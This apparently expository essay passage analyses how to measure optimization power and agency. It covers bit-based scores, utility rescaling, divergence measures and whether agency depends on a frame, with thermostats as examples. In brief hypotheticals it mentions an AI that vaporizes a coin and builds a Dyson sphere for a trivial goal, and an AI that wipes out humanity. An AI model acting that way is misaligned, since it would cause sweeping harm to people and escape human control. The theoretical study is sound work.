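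The puzzle about size is real, and it is another reason to measure the target without the driver. But the argument about possibility proves too much. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Anyone who says that the friend's other journeys exist only in an observer's mind should say the same about the fragility of an unbroken glass. And although the predictor is certain of the actual journey, it can still put a different house into the equations and get a definite answer.

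Whether the car arrives in each case doesn't depend on what anyone knows, once somebody has specified the destination, the alterations and the time at which to check. The specification is not part of the physics. The figure of 97 out of 100 gives every house equal weight. If half of the alterations were closed bridges instead of different houses, the figure might be much lower. If the predictor altered the friend's memory so that she no longer knew the city, the car would seldom arrive, but we would probably say that we were testing a different driver.

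The apparent destination can depend on when the predictor checks. From nearly every starting point, the car will be at the airport when the flight is boarding and outside the friend's house at midnight, after she has driven home. Flint's definition suits a state in which a system settles better than one it passes through once, so at first sight it favours the house. But the airport was the friend's destination only because her passenger had a plane to catch. If the flight were cancelled before they set off, she would probably not drive there, and the car would still be at her house at midnight.

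## One outcome ranked by two sets of preferences

The friend and her passenger both wanted the car to reach the airport, so we could use either person's preferences to score the journey. Suppose instead that a machine picks one of 1,024 outcomes, all equally likely without it, and that its choice is first in its own ranking but 600th in ours. The choice scores 10 bits on the machine's ranking, where only one outcome is at least as good, and 0.77 bits on ours, where 600 are. Our score is well below the 1.44 bits that a random draw scores on average.

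The 10 bits help us predict the machine. If somebody rules out the outcome it picked, we can expect it to produce the next one in its own ranking, wherever that falls in ours. The 0.77 bits help us decide whether to use the machine, since a random draw would give us something better 58% of the time. A more powerful machine wouldn't help if its ranking were unrelated to ours, because its top outcome would still be a random draw from our ranking. A machine that finds the best of a million outcomes scores 20 bits on its own ranking and still averages about 1.44 bits on ours.

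### The Corolla and the photon

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts use both kinds of ranking. *Optimization* defines the term using the process's own "implicit or explicit preference ordering". But the post's example of a Toyota Corolla has no preferences, and Yudkowsky ranks it by those of its human users. He writes that if we mixed up the parts of its air conditioner, nearly every result would be lower in *our* ordering. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that we can call the car optimized because it is useful for other things we value, even though we value it little for its own sake.

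This causes no trouble as long as Toyota's designers want to build what drivers like. But suppose the company would earn more from a car whose air conditioner breaks just after the warranty runs out. That car would score higher on the designers' ranking than on the drivers', and we couldn't say how optimized it was without saying whose ranking we were using.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found a more extreme mismatch in the example of the switch that saves the world and the photon of waste heat. They wondered whether another mind might notice only the photon and think "photon maximiser accidentally hits switch".

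Such a mind could rank outcomes by their photons and calculate a score, but its claim that the person is aiming at photons is easy to test. Someone who wanted photons would do much better to ignore the switch and turn on a small lamp, which gives off more than a billion billion photons a second. Someone who wanted to save the world would be just as willing to force the switch without releasing a photon, for instance by using up a blank bit of computer memory. Ranking by photons therefore predicts the person's behavior badly, though it remains a possible way to judge the result, just as our ranking is for the machine.

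### Reading a ranking off behaviour

To score a system on its own ranking, we have to find out what that ranking is. If we infer it from the same choice we then score, the target is post hoc, and even a broken machine that picks at random gets 10 bits.

Watching for longer doesn't help if we use the same observations both to infer the preferences and to score the ball against them. In an example from the discussion of these measures, a ball rolls downhill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. We might infer that the ball "prefers" the holes in that order. If all three are equally likely in the baseline, they score 1.58, 0.58 and 0 bits, and the ball averages 1.17 bits. A ball that landed in each hole equally often would average 0.72. But if the frequencies for the large and small holes were swapped, we would reverse the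 ranking and the average would still be 1.17. Whenever the ball lands in some holes more often than others, a ranking made this way gives it an above-chance score.

We can avoid the circularity by fixing the ranking before the choice we score. Once the machine has picked outcome 317, we can predict that it will pick 317 again from a different starting point. If it does, we can credit it with the second 10 bits, because a random machine would repeat the choice only once in 1,024 tries on average.

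We can also look for the ranking inside the system. Suppose the machine stores a table of scores that puts outcome 12 first, but it runs out of time and settles for the outcome ranked 40th. It then scores 4.7 bits, so this method allows for partial success. The method is fallible, though, since in the CoinRun experiments one part of the agent's network suggested a different target than its moves did.

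Sometimes we can recognize optimization while knowing very little about the ranking. Yudkowsky imagines that we find alien machinery with flexible cables that carry large currents without resistance, even at high temperatures. Whatever the aliens used the electricity for, the cables are extremely good at moving it, so we can score them on that smaller problem. This only requires assuming that somebody wanted to move electricity.

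Even with the right ranking, the score doesn't measure a system's general abilities, because it also depends on how demanding the goal is. One comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on the next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell that collects a star's energy) to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so the AI scores only about 1 bit. According to another example in the comments, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein.

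### Judging by our own preferences

If we score the machine on our own ranking, we don't have to infer anything from its behaviour. But the score then depends on who is judging, as it did when the driver and the scrap dealer ranked the Corolla.

Ranking outcomes by human preferences would defeat one of Yudkowsky's purposes. He wanted to discuss AI that could greatly harm or benefit humanity, and he stressed that some powerful minds would steer toward futures that are not good. An AI that wiped out humanity would count as a weak optimizer under a human ranking.

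A machine that always brings about our worst outcome scores 0 bits every time. A machine that picks at random has only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of hitting that outcome five times in a row, so five zeros in a row are strong evidence of optimization. If we reverse our ranking, the first machine scores 10 bits each time. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't require reversing the ranking, because it scores reliable failure as highly as reliable success.

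How useful such a machine could be depends on the number of options. An adviser who always recommends the worse of two options is as helpful as one who always recommends the better, because we can pick the other option. An adviser who always recommends the worst of 1,024 options rules out only that one and leaves us to choose among the other 1,023.

The machine may rank our worst outcome first by coincidence, rather than because we dislike it. To find out, we could make that outcome impossible and let the machine choose again. If it is working against us, it will pick the outcome we rank second to last. Otherwise, its next choice could be anywhere in our ranking.

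### When an ordering isn't enough

The scores so far use only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Altair thinks an ordering is enough for optimization in general, and that utilities matter only for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results.

The 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that anyone who compares optimizers will need numerical utilities as well as an ordering of outcomes. Suppose one machine reaches the best outcome half of the time and the third best the other half, while another reaches the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best 10% of the time. We can't tell from the ordering alone which does better on average. An ordering does settle some such comparisons. If the second machine reached the second best and the fourth best half of the time each, the first machine would do better on average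 whatever the utilities were.

Results that vary over time raise the same problem. We can compare machines by their best, worst or median day. Someone who goes by the best day will favour a machine that does very well once, while someone who goes by the worst day will favour one that never does very badly. We can't average positions in an ordering. We could number the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and so on and average those numbers, but the equal steps would be arbitrary. Altair commented that he never adds up results over time, because he thinks only the later state counts.

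We could average bits instead, but bits measure how rare an outcome is in the baseline, not how much anyone wants it. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave an example in 2023. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The first action has the higher average utility (3 against 2), but the second averages more bits (0.79 against 0.58). Averaging bits commits us to an attitude to risk that comes from the baseline and may not match the machine's or ours.

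Yudkowsky accepts in *Optimization* that judging choices with uncertain results requires a utility function. We can then ask how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. But expected utility depends on whose probabilities we use. If we use our own and the system knows more than we do, its plan may look mediocre to us, and we will underestimate the system. The main sign of this would be results that are consistently better than we expected.

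Utilities also have no fixed zero or unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent acts as if they were maximizing the average value of some utility function. As with rewards, we can add a constant to that function or multiply it by a positive number without changing the choices it represents. These changes shouldn't affect a measure of optimization either, but they do affect several proposed measures.

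One of Altair's early ideas, adapted to compare two situations, was to divide the gain in expected utility by the size of the initial expected utility. A rise from 2 to 3 then scores 0.5. If we add 100 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 102 to 103 and scores about 0.01.

Measuring utility from the worst outcome solves this problem but makes the result depend on outcomes that cannot happen. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best one contributes two thirds of the total, which we could convert to 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 to the list and measure from there, the best outcome contributes only about a third, or 1.58 bits.

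### Utilities as code lengths

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, seems at first to give utility a natural unit. He turns a utility function u into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. In base 2, the formula is

P(x) = 2^u(x) / (the sum of 2^u over all outcomes)

An efficient code for this distribution uses −log₂ P(x) bits to describe outcome x, which equals a constant minus u(x). Raising the average utility by 1 therefore shortens the average description by 1 bit. In Wentworth's example, someone who wants a house uses a code that gives short descriptions to worlds with the house and long ones to worlds with piles of timber, so building the house shortens the world's description.

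But if we double the utilities, we also double the savings in bits.

| Outcome | Utility | Bits to describe it | Utility doubled | Bits to describe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Middle | 1 | 1.81 | 2 | 2.39 |
| Best | 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.39 |

Going from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits on the first scale and 4 on the second, although both scales represent the same preferences. Wentworth points out that each utility function corresponds to a whole family of distributions, one for each choice of scale. His equivalence is correct, but its bits are just units of utility.

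A commenter on the post imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest. Even if this person gets what they want, specifying the state takes 99.58 bits instead of 100. The commenter objected that such a tiny reduction might accompany a large gain in utility. Wentworth replied that a small number is appropriate because the target is so large, and that compression, unlike utility, gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. He is right about the size of the target, and Yudkowsky's formula gives the same 0.42 bits. But this number comes from counting states, whereas the difference in length between a liked state and a hated one in Wentworth's code still depends on the scale.

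The same commenter described a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row both score about 44 bits, because each is one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, but filling the top row takes more work. Wentworth answered that energy matters because we could have used it for something else, so we should include the rest of the world in the description. The score then depends on what else somebody might want to do with the energy.

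If a system makes mistakes, the frequencies of its choices may give us a unit for measuring utility. Suppose it picks an outcome with a utility of 1 twice as often as one with a utility of 0. One unit of utility then corresponds to 1 bit in its choices. If we double the utilities, one unit corresponds to half a bit, so the difference between the two outcomes is still 1 bit.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give a reason to expect such an exchange rate. Finding the best action uses resources, which they treat as information costs, and they derive a "free utility" principle that accounts for these costs. How much utility a bit of deliberation is worth could then be a fact about the decision-maker. But we couldn't learn the rate by watching a system that always picks the better outcome, because it would make the same choices however its utilities were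 scaled.

### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were looking for a measure that would do for utility what Claude Shannon's measure of information did for probability. They compare a default distribution p with the distribution pₐ that an action produces, and started with six requirements for the score:

- It changes only slightly if p, pₐ or the utilities change slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change it.
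- Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it.
- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If an action amounts to a lottery between two others, its score is the corresponding average of theirs.

They proved that a measure meets all six exactly when it has the form

score = the average of v under pₐ

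where v is the original utility function with a new zero and a new unit. The zero makes the average of v under p equal to zero, and the unit has to vary smoothly with p and the utilities. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, provided they aren't equal.

The proof goes as follows.

1. By the lottery requirement, the score is an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. Call these numbers v.
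2. Since rescaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change the score, v depends only on the preferences (and on p).
3. Averages of v rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, v and the original utilities can then differ only in their zero and unit.
4. Since the score is zero when expected utility doesn't change, the average of v under p must be zero.

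The requirements are consistent but lead back to expected utility. The baseline fixes the zero, but somebody still has to choose the unit. An ingenious choice might still produce an interesting measure, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took their result as moderately strong evidence against this.

Yudkowsky's measure passes the tests for rescaling, adding a constant and lotteries but fails the other three. The example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 shows that a better action can get a lower score, and blind tosses show that doing nothing useful can score above zero. The score can also jump when preferences change gradually. A marble in cup B scores 2 bits. If its owner slowly comes to like cup C more, the score stays at 2 until C is as good as B, then drops to 1.42.

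It isn't obvious that we should want all six. A commenter imagined someone who wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it has to get the higher score, although the robbery seems harder to do. The reply was that perhaps we want to credit only useful optimization, which is reasonable only if the score is supposed to measure success rather than skill.

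### Garrabrant's measure

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the lottery requirement. He would first measure how much an action disturbs the default distribution, regardless of what anyone wants. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. An action that replaces one outcome with an equally good one scores zero, even if it causes a large disturbance.

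To measure disturbance, we can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

which is the average number of extra bits we need if we describe outcomes drawn from p in a code designed for q. The score is the smallest D(p‖q) for any distribution q whose expected utility is at least as high as that of pₐ.

Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and an action raises the probability of the good one.

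| Probability of the good outcome | Average bits, Yudkowsky | Bits, Garrabrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Garrabrant's measure gives zero bits for no improvement, as it should, but it gives infinitely many for certainty, such as setting Yudkowsky's switch to 1 with no chance of error. If we swap p and q in the divergence, setting the switch with certainty scores 1 bit, but the sudden jumps return. A marble that is certain to land in cup A would score 3 bits, but only 2 as soon as its owner liked cup B equally well.

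Without the lottery requirement, we also can't calculate the score from scores for single outcomes. To apply Garrabrant's measure to the machine with 1,024 options, we need to know how likely it was to pick each one.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel cover actions that make things worse by subtracting the smallest disturbance that would restore a result as good as the default. The combined measure meets the other five requirements. They note that this treats the loss as accidental damage. For deliberate harm, they would instead use the smallest disturbance that makes things at least as bad.

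If a machine cuts the probability of the good outcome from 50% to 1%, it scores −0.92 bits if the harm is accidental and −2.33 bits if it is deliberate. The probabilities and our preferences are the same in both cases, so to choose between the two scores we need to know how the machine itself ranks the outcomes.

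## The thermostat: is agency always relative to a frame?

To ask how a machine itself ranks outcomes, we have to treat it as separate from its surroundings, with aims of its own. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether anything fits this description depends on choices that someone must make first. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Building on a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, they list four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Checking each condition requires a choice, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

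Their main example is a thermostat. Suppose a working one switches a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. A broken one gives the instruction "20 degrees" whatever happens in the room.

### Four commitments

We could draw the boundary around the box on the wall, around the box and the heater, or around both and the person who set the dial. By itself, the box turns temperatures into electrical signals, and the system warms the room only if it includes the heater. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which we can count a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

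To decide whether the thermostat is the source of its actions, we need a list of causes, and we can only list causes that our model includes. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we don't usually call the fall the wall's own action, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to act by itself. The thermostat is harder to classify because we could trace its switching to the weather, to the switch inside it or to the engineer who designed the switch.

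The triviality objection applies to goals too, since even the broken thermostat could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, so Abel and colleagues conclude that we need a further principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

Whether the working thermostat adapts depends on what we count as adapting. It changes its output when the temperature changes, but its rule for doing so stays the same. The broken thermostat fails on either standard. However, Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by several of them that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful. Even the broken thermostat could count as adaptive if we described its behaviour using two basic rules, one that calls for 20 degrees in even minutes and 25 in odd minutes, and another that does the reverse.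 A thermostat that always calls for 20 is then switching rules every minute. But it switches by the clock and ignores its inputs, so it still fails if adapting means responding to inputs.

Two of the four commitments, the boundary and the variables, determine what we measure. The other two, the standards for goals and adaptation, determine which results we call agency, though Abel and colleagues treat all four alike. Changing the minimum height for a mountain, for example, can change whether a hill counts as one but not how high the hill is. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether the working thermostat adapts but agree about everything it would do.

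### Moving the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that plays a video game from a shrunken version of the screen. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program plays the same way in both cases, but moving the boundary between agent and environment changes several standard quantities in reinforcement learning theory.

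Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. A learner that can't tell the situations apart predicts 0.5 in both. If this limitation is counted as part of the learner, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, so both of its predictions are wrong. If the limitation is counted as part of the environment, there is only one situation, worth 0.5 on average, and the prediction is correct. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, even though the learner has only one possible action in both.

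Moving the boundary between a system and its surroundings can also change the best achievable result. Suppose a system has to call a coin that it sees through a blurred camera, and it always calls heads, winning half the time. If the camera counts as part of the surroundings, no policy could do better. If it counts as part of the system, the surroundings offer a clear view of the coin, so the best policy wins every time and the system does half as well as it could. Jiang describes an extreme boundary that puts every future chance event into the starting state, so that the best policy is that of an agent who knows in advance how every coin will land.

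Abel and colleagues cite Jiang for the quantities that depend on the boundary, but other quantities don't. The system wins half of its calls whichever side of the boundary the camera is on. More generally, according to Jiang, the average reward of a fixed policy from its usual starting conditions is the same for every boundary. Jiang also reworks the theorem so that its assumptions and guarantee don't depend on the boundary, and the smallest example then gets 0.5 under both descriptions. So we need a boundary to compare a system with the best possible agent, but not to count how often it reaches a given target.

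### One thermometer, four models

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A working thermostat isn't an agent either, because if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

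They turn this definition into an experimental test. Every variable in a causal model has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its direct causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, in a way that any agent present could learn about, and checks whether other mechanisms change in response. A variable X is a decision aimed at Y if three things hold:

1. The mechanism of X responds to a change in the mechanism of Y.
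2. It still responds when Y no longer affects anything else, so Y matters for its own sake.
3. It stops responding when X no longer affects anything, so X was changing for the sake of its effects.

They use a thermometer to show how the result depends on the variables. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. Suppose the only question is whether the thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit. Two mechanisms can change. The workshop may follow the symbols on the blueprint or reverse them, and customers may use either scale.

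| Workshop | Customers' scale | Blueprint shows | Thermometer shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows symbols | Celsius | Celsius | Celsius |
| Follows symbols | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit |
| Reverses symbols | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
| Reverses symbols | Fahrenheit | Celsius | Fahrenheit |

If a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correctness. The designer changes the blueprint when customers change their scale, and correctness affects nothing else in the model. If the workshop built Celsius thermometers whatever the blueprint showed, the designer would have no reason to change it. The thermometer isn't an aim in itself, because if it no longer affected the readings, the designer would stop caring how the workshop interpreted the blueprint's symbols.

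Somebody else might leave variables out.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Thermometer | None | None |

If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is whatever determines which thermometer the workshop produces, and that includes the designer. This mechanism responds to the customers' scale, so the thermometer counts as the decision. If the model leaves out correctness instead, the designer still adjusts the blueprint to the workshop's habits to get the same thermometer, so the thermometer counts as the aim. The last model has no other mechanism to change, so the test finds no agent.

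These results don't contradict one another, because they all describe the same designer, workshop and customers. They also follow a pattern that Kenton and colleagues describe. If a model omits something that an agent values, the variables that directly cause it are labelled as aims instead. If the model omits a decision, the variables that decision directly affects are labelled as decisions instead. Kenton and colleagues also restrict which variables a modeller can include. An experimenter must be able to measure and change every variable, and no value of one variable can logically rule out a value of another.

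### What velocity has that agency lacks

The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with velocity, which has an exact rule for converting between frames. For a train passing a car at everyday speeds, the conversion is

v′ = v − u

where v is the train's velocity relative to the track, u is the car's, and v′ is the train's velocity relative to the car. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as how fast two trains approach each other and whether they collide. Observers in different frames therefore have nothing to argue about, because each can work out what the others will measure.

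Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency. They call their argument "purely philosophical", and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, yet repeatedly describe the choice as arbitrary. Having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A driver worried about hitting the car in front, for example, has a good reason to measure speed relative to that car.

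The nearest thing to a conversion rule is in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which asks when a group of agents counts as a single agent. It uses a condition for when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. We can make a change in the detailed model and translate the result into coarse terms, or translate the change first and make it in the coarse model. If the coarse model is faithful, both routes give the same result. A model that leaves out the blueprint passes this test, because customers who switch to Fahrenheit get Fahrenheit thermometers in both the detailed and the coarse model. The model without correctness can't represent that switch, so its predictions hold only while the customers keep to one scale.

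Jørgensen and colleagues apply the condition to a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues raised about a common kind of learning program. Like the CoinRun agent, such a program has a critic that is trained to predict the reward. Its other part chooses actions that the critic rates highly. The detailed model has two agents, neither of which maximizes the reward, while the coarse model has a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is valid, so both descriptions are correct and we can calculate one from the other.

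A coarse description can also fail. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, people voted on pollution levels. Jørgensen and colleagues altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this reduced the error by 95.0% under a voting system that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote decided. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided, though such a country would be hard to predict under any description. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be one principle for choosing frames. Here, that principle would support treating a country as an agent under the first two voting systems but not the third.

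One limit on agency holds across some changes of frame. Jørgensen and colleagues first exclude trivial agents, such as anything with a constant utility, by requiring an agent's rule to differ between at least two circumstances. They then prove that a variable in a coarse model can't be an agent in this sense if the detailed mechanisms behind it never respond to any others, provided that the coarse model keeps every distinction among the variable's direct causes and can represent the full range of changes. A finished thermostat's rule never responds to changes elsewhere, so the thermostat isn't an agent under any coarser description that meets these conditions.

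This is still much less than physicists have for velocity. They can convert a velocity from one frame to another and back, but we can't recover a detailed model from a coarse one, because many detailed models share the same coarse model. There is also no formula for converting a degree of agency from one frame to another.

The system can also restrict which beliefs and goals we attribute to it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of its internal states as beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't fully see the state of its surroundings.) The attributed beliefs must change with the system's inputs as Bayes' theorem requires, and its actions must be the best given those beliefs and the attributed goal.

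For example, suppose that a thermostat's state is "on" after it reads "cold" and "off" after it reads "warm". We could interpret "on" as being 90% sure that the room is cold, and "off" as being 90% sure that it is warm. This interpretation is consistent if the thermostat wants the heater on only when the room is cold, and believes that its thermometer is right 90% of the time and that the room has a 50% chance of being cold each minute, independently of earlier minutes. If it instead believes that the room never changes, the interpretation is inconsistent, because two cold readings in a row should raise its confidence that the room is cold to 98.8%, and it has no third state to represent this.

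An interpretation with 80% in place of 90% would also work, so more than one interpretation fits the thermostat. The beliefs attributed to it don't have to be true either, since no real room behaves like a series of coin tosses. Biehl and Virgo ignore how the system came to exist, so they can count the thermostat on its own as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues count it only together with its makers. They disagree because they define agents differently, and a rule for changing frames wouldn't resolve that.

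### Does information processing avoid the choice?

In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so no longer an objective feature. This doesn't follow, because velocity is relative to a frame but still objective, and a velocity measured in one frame can be converted to another. The objection is stronger against the standards for goals and adaptation. If those were arbitrary, two people could reach opposite verdicts on whether a thermostat is an agent, with no rule for converting one verdict into the other.

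Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system processes information instead. They distinguish three classes:

- **Class I** systems respond to the present input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have memory, but transform their inputs by a fixed rule.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class isn't enough. In symbols, a Class III system has an output R and a rule T that follow

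Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

apart from random noise, where I is the input and G describes how the rule changes.

But a system's class depends on what we call its rule and what we call its state. A thermostat might lower its own threshold by a tenth of a degree each time it switches the heater on. If we count the threshold as part of the rule, the rule changes with the thermostat's outputs, which makes it Class III. If we count the threshold as a stored number, the thermostat has a memory and follows a fixed rule for using and updating it, which makes it Class II. Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I, even ones that adjust a threshold. In their simulation, the thermostat switches according to a timed signal from outside, whereas a real thermostat responds to the temperature. They also list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although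 engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control.

The same relabelling works for any Class III system that fits the equations. If we count T as part of the system's state, G is a fixed rule for updating that state. Kagan and colleagues reason similarly about the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has received. They place it in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed equation. Their Class III example is a memristor that also adjusts the strength and baseline of its input, but those adjustments follow fixed equations too.

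They find a real difference between the two devices. In a simulation, they fed both a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and estimated how strongly each responded over four-second windows. The ordinary memristor settled at a constant response, while the adaptive one became more sensitive as the frequency rose. Anyone who used the same inputs, outputs and windows would get the same result, so the criterion is objective in the way velocity is, once someone has chosen what to measure. But Kagan and colleagues note that too long a window can average out the adaptation, so someone must also choose the timescale.

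### Looking for a better frame

Several works from 2026 accept that measuring agency requires a frame and try to limit the problems this causes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a stated way of describing the system and stated time horizons. It denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect", and compares systems only when these choices match, as we would compare two trains' speeds relative to the same track.

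*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) moves the boundary inside the system, between two levels. The body and its surroundings together form the lower level, and agency belongs to the higher level, which has its own dynamical law. We then don't have to decide whether Bohr's stick is part of the person, but separating the levels brings back the problem of finding a privileged coarse-graining.

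A bolder proposal is to use a formula to choose the frame. According to *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), the most physically meaningful description of an agent is the combination of boundary and internal encoding that maximizes the paper's measures of intelligence and consciousness. This would remove the observer's choice if one combination scored highest on both measures. But the combination that maximizes one may not maximize the other, and someone who doubts the measures has no reason to accept a boundary based on them.

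*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) starts from a boundary that the observer specifies, and suggests that future work check whether results hold across all plausible boundaries. It also constructs pairs of simple controllers that transmit exactly the same information but have opposite effects. A correctly wired thermostat and one wired backwards would be such a pair. Both pass on as much information about the temperature, but the backwards one heats the room when it is already warm.

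We can try their check on the thermostat. Suppose somebody opens a window on a cold day and closes it an hour later. With the correct wiring, the room returns to about 20 degrees, and with the wires reversed, it stays cold. This is true whether we define the system as the box, the box and the heater, or the whole house. But the boundary does affect whether the system would adapt to a heater that cools. The answer changes from no to yes when we include the designers.
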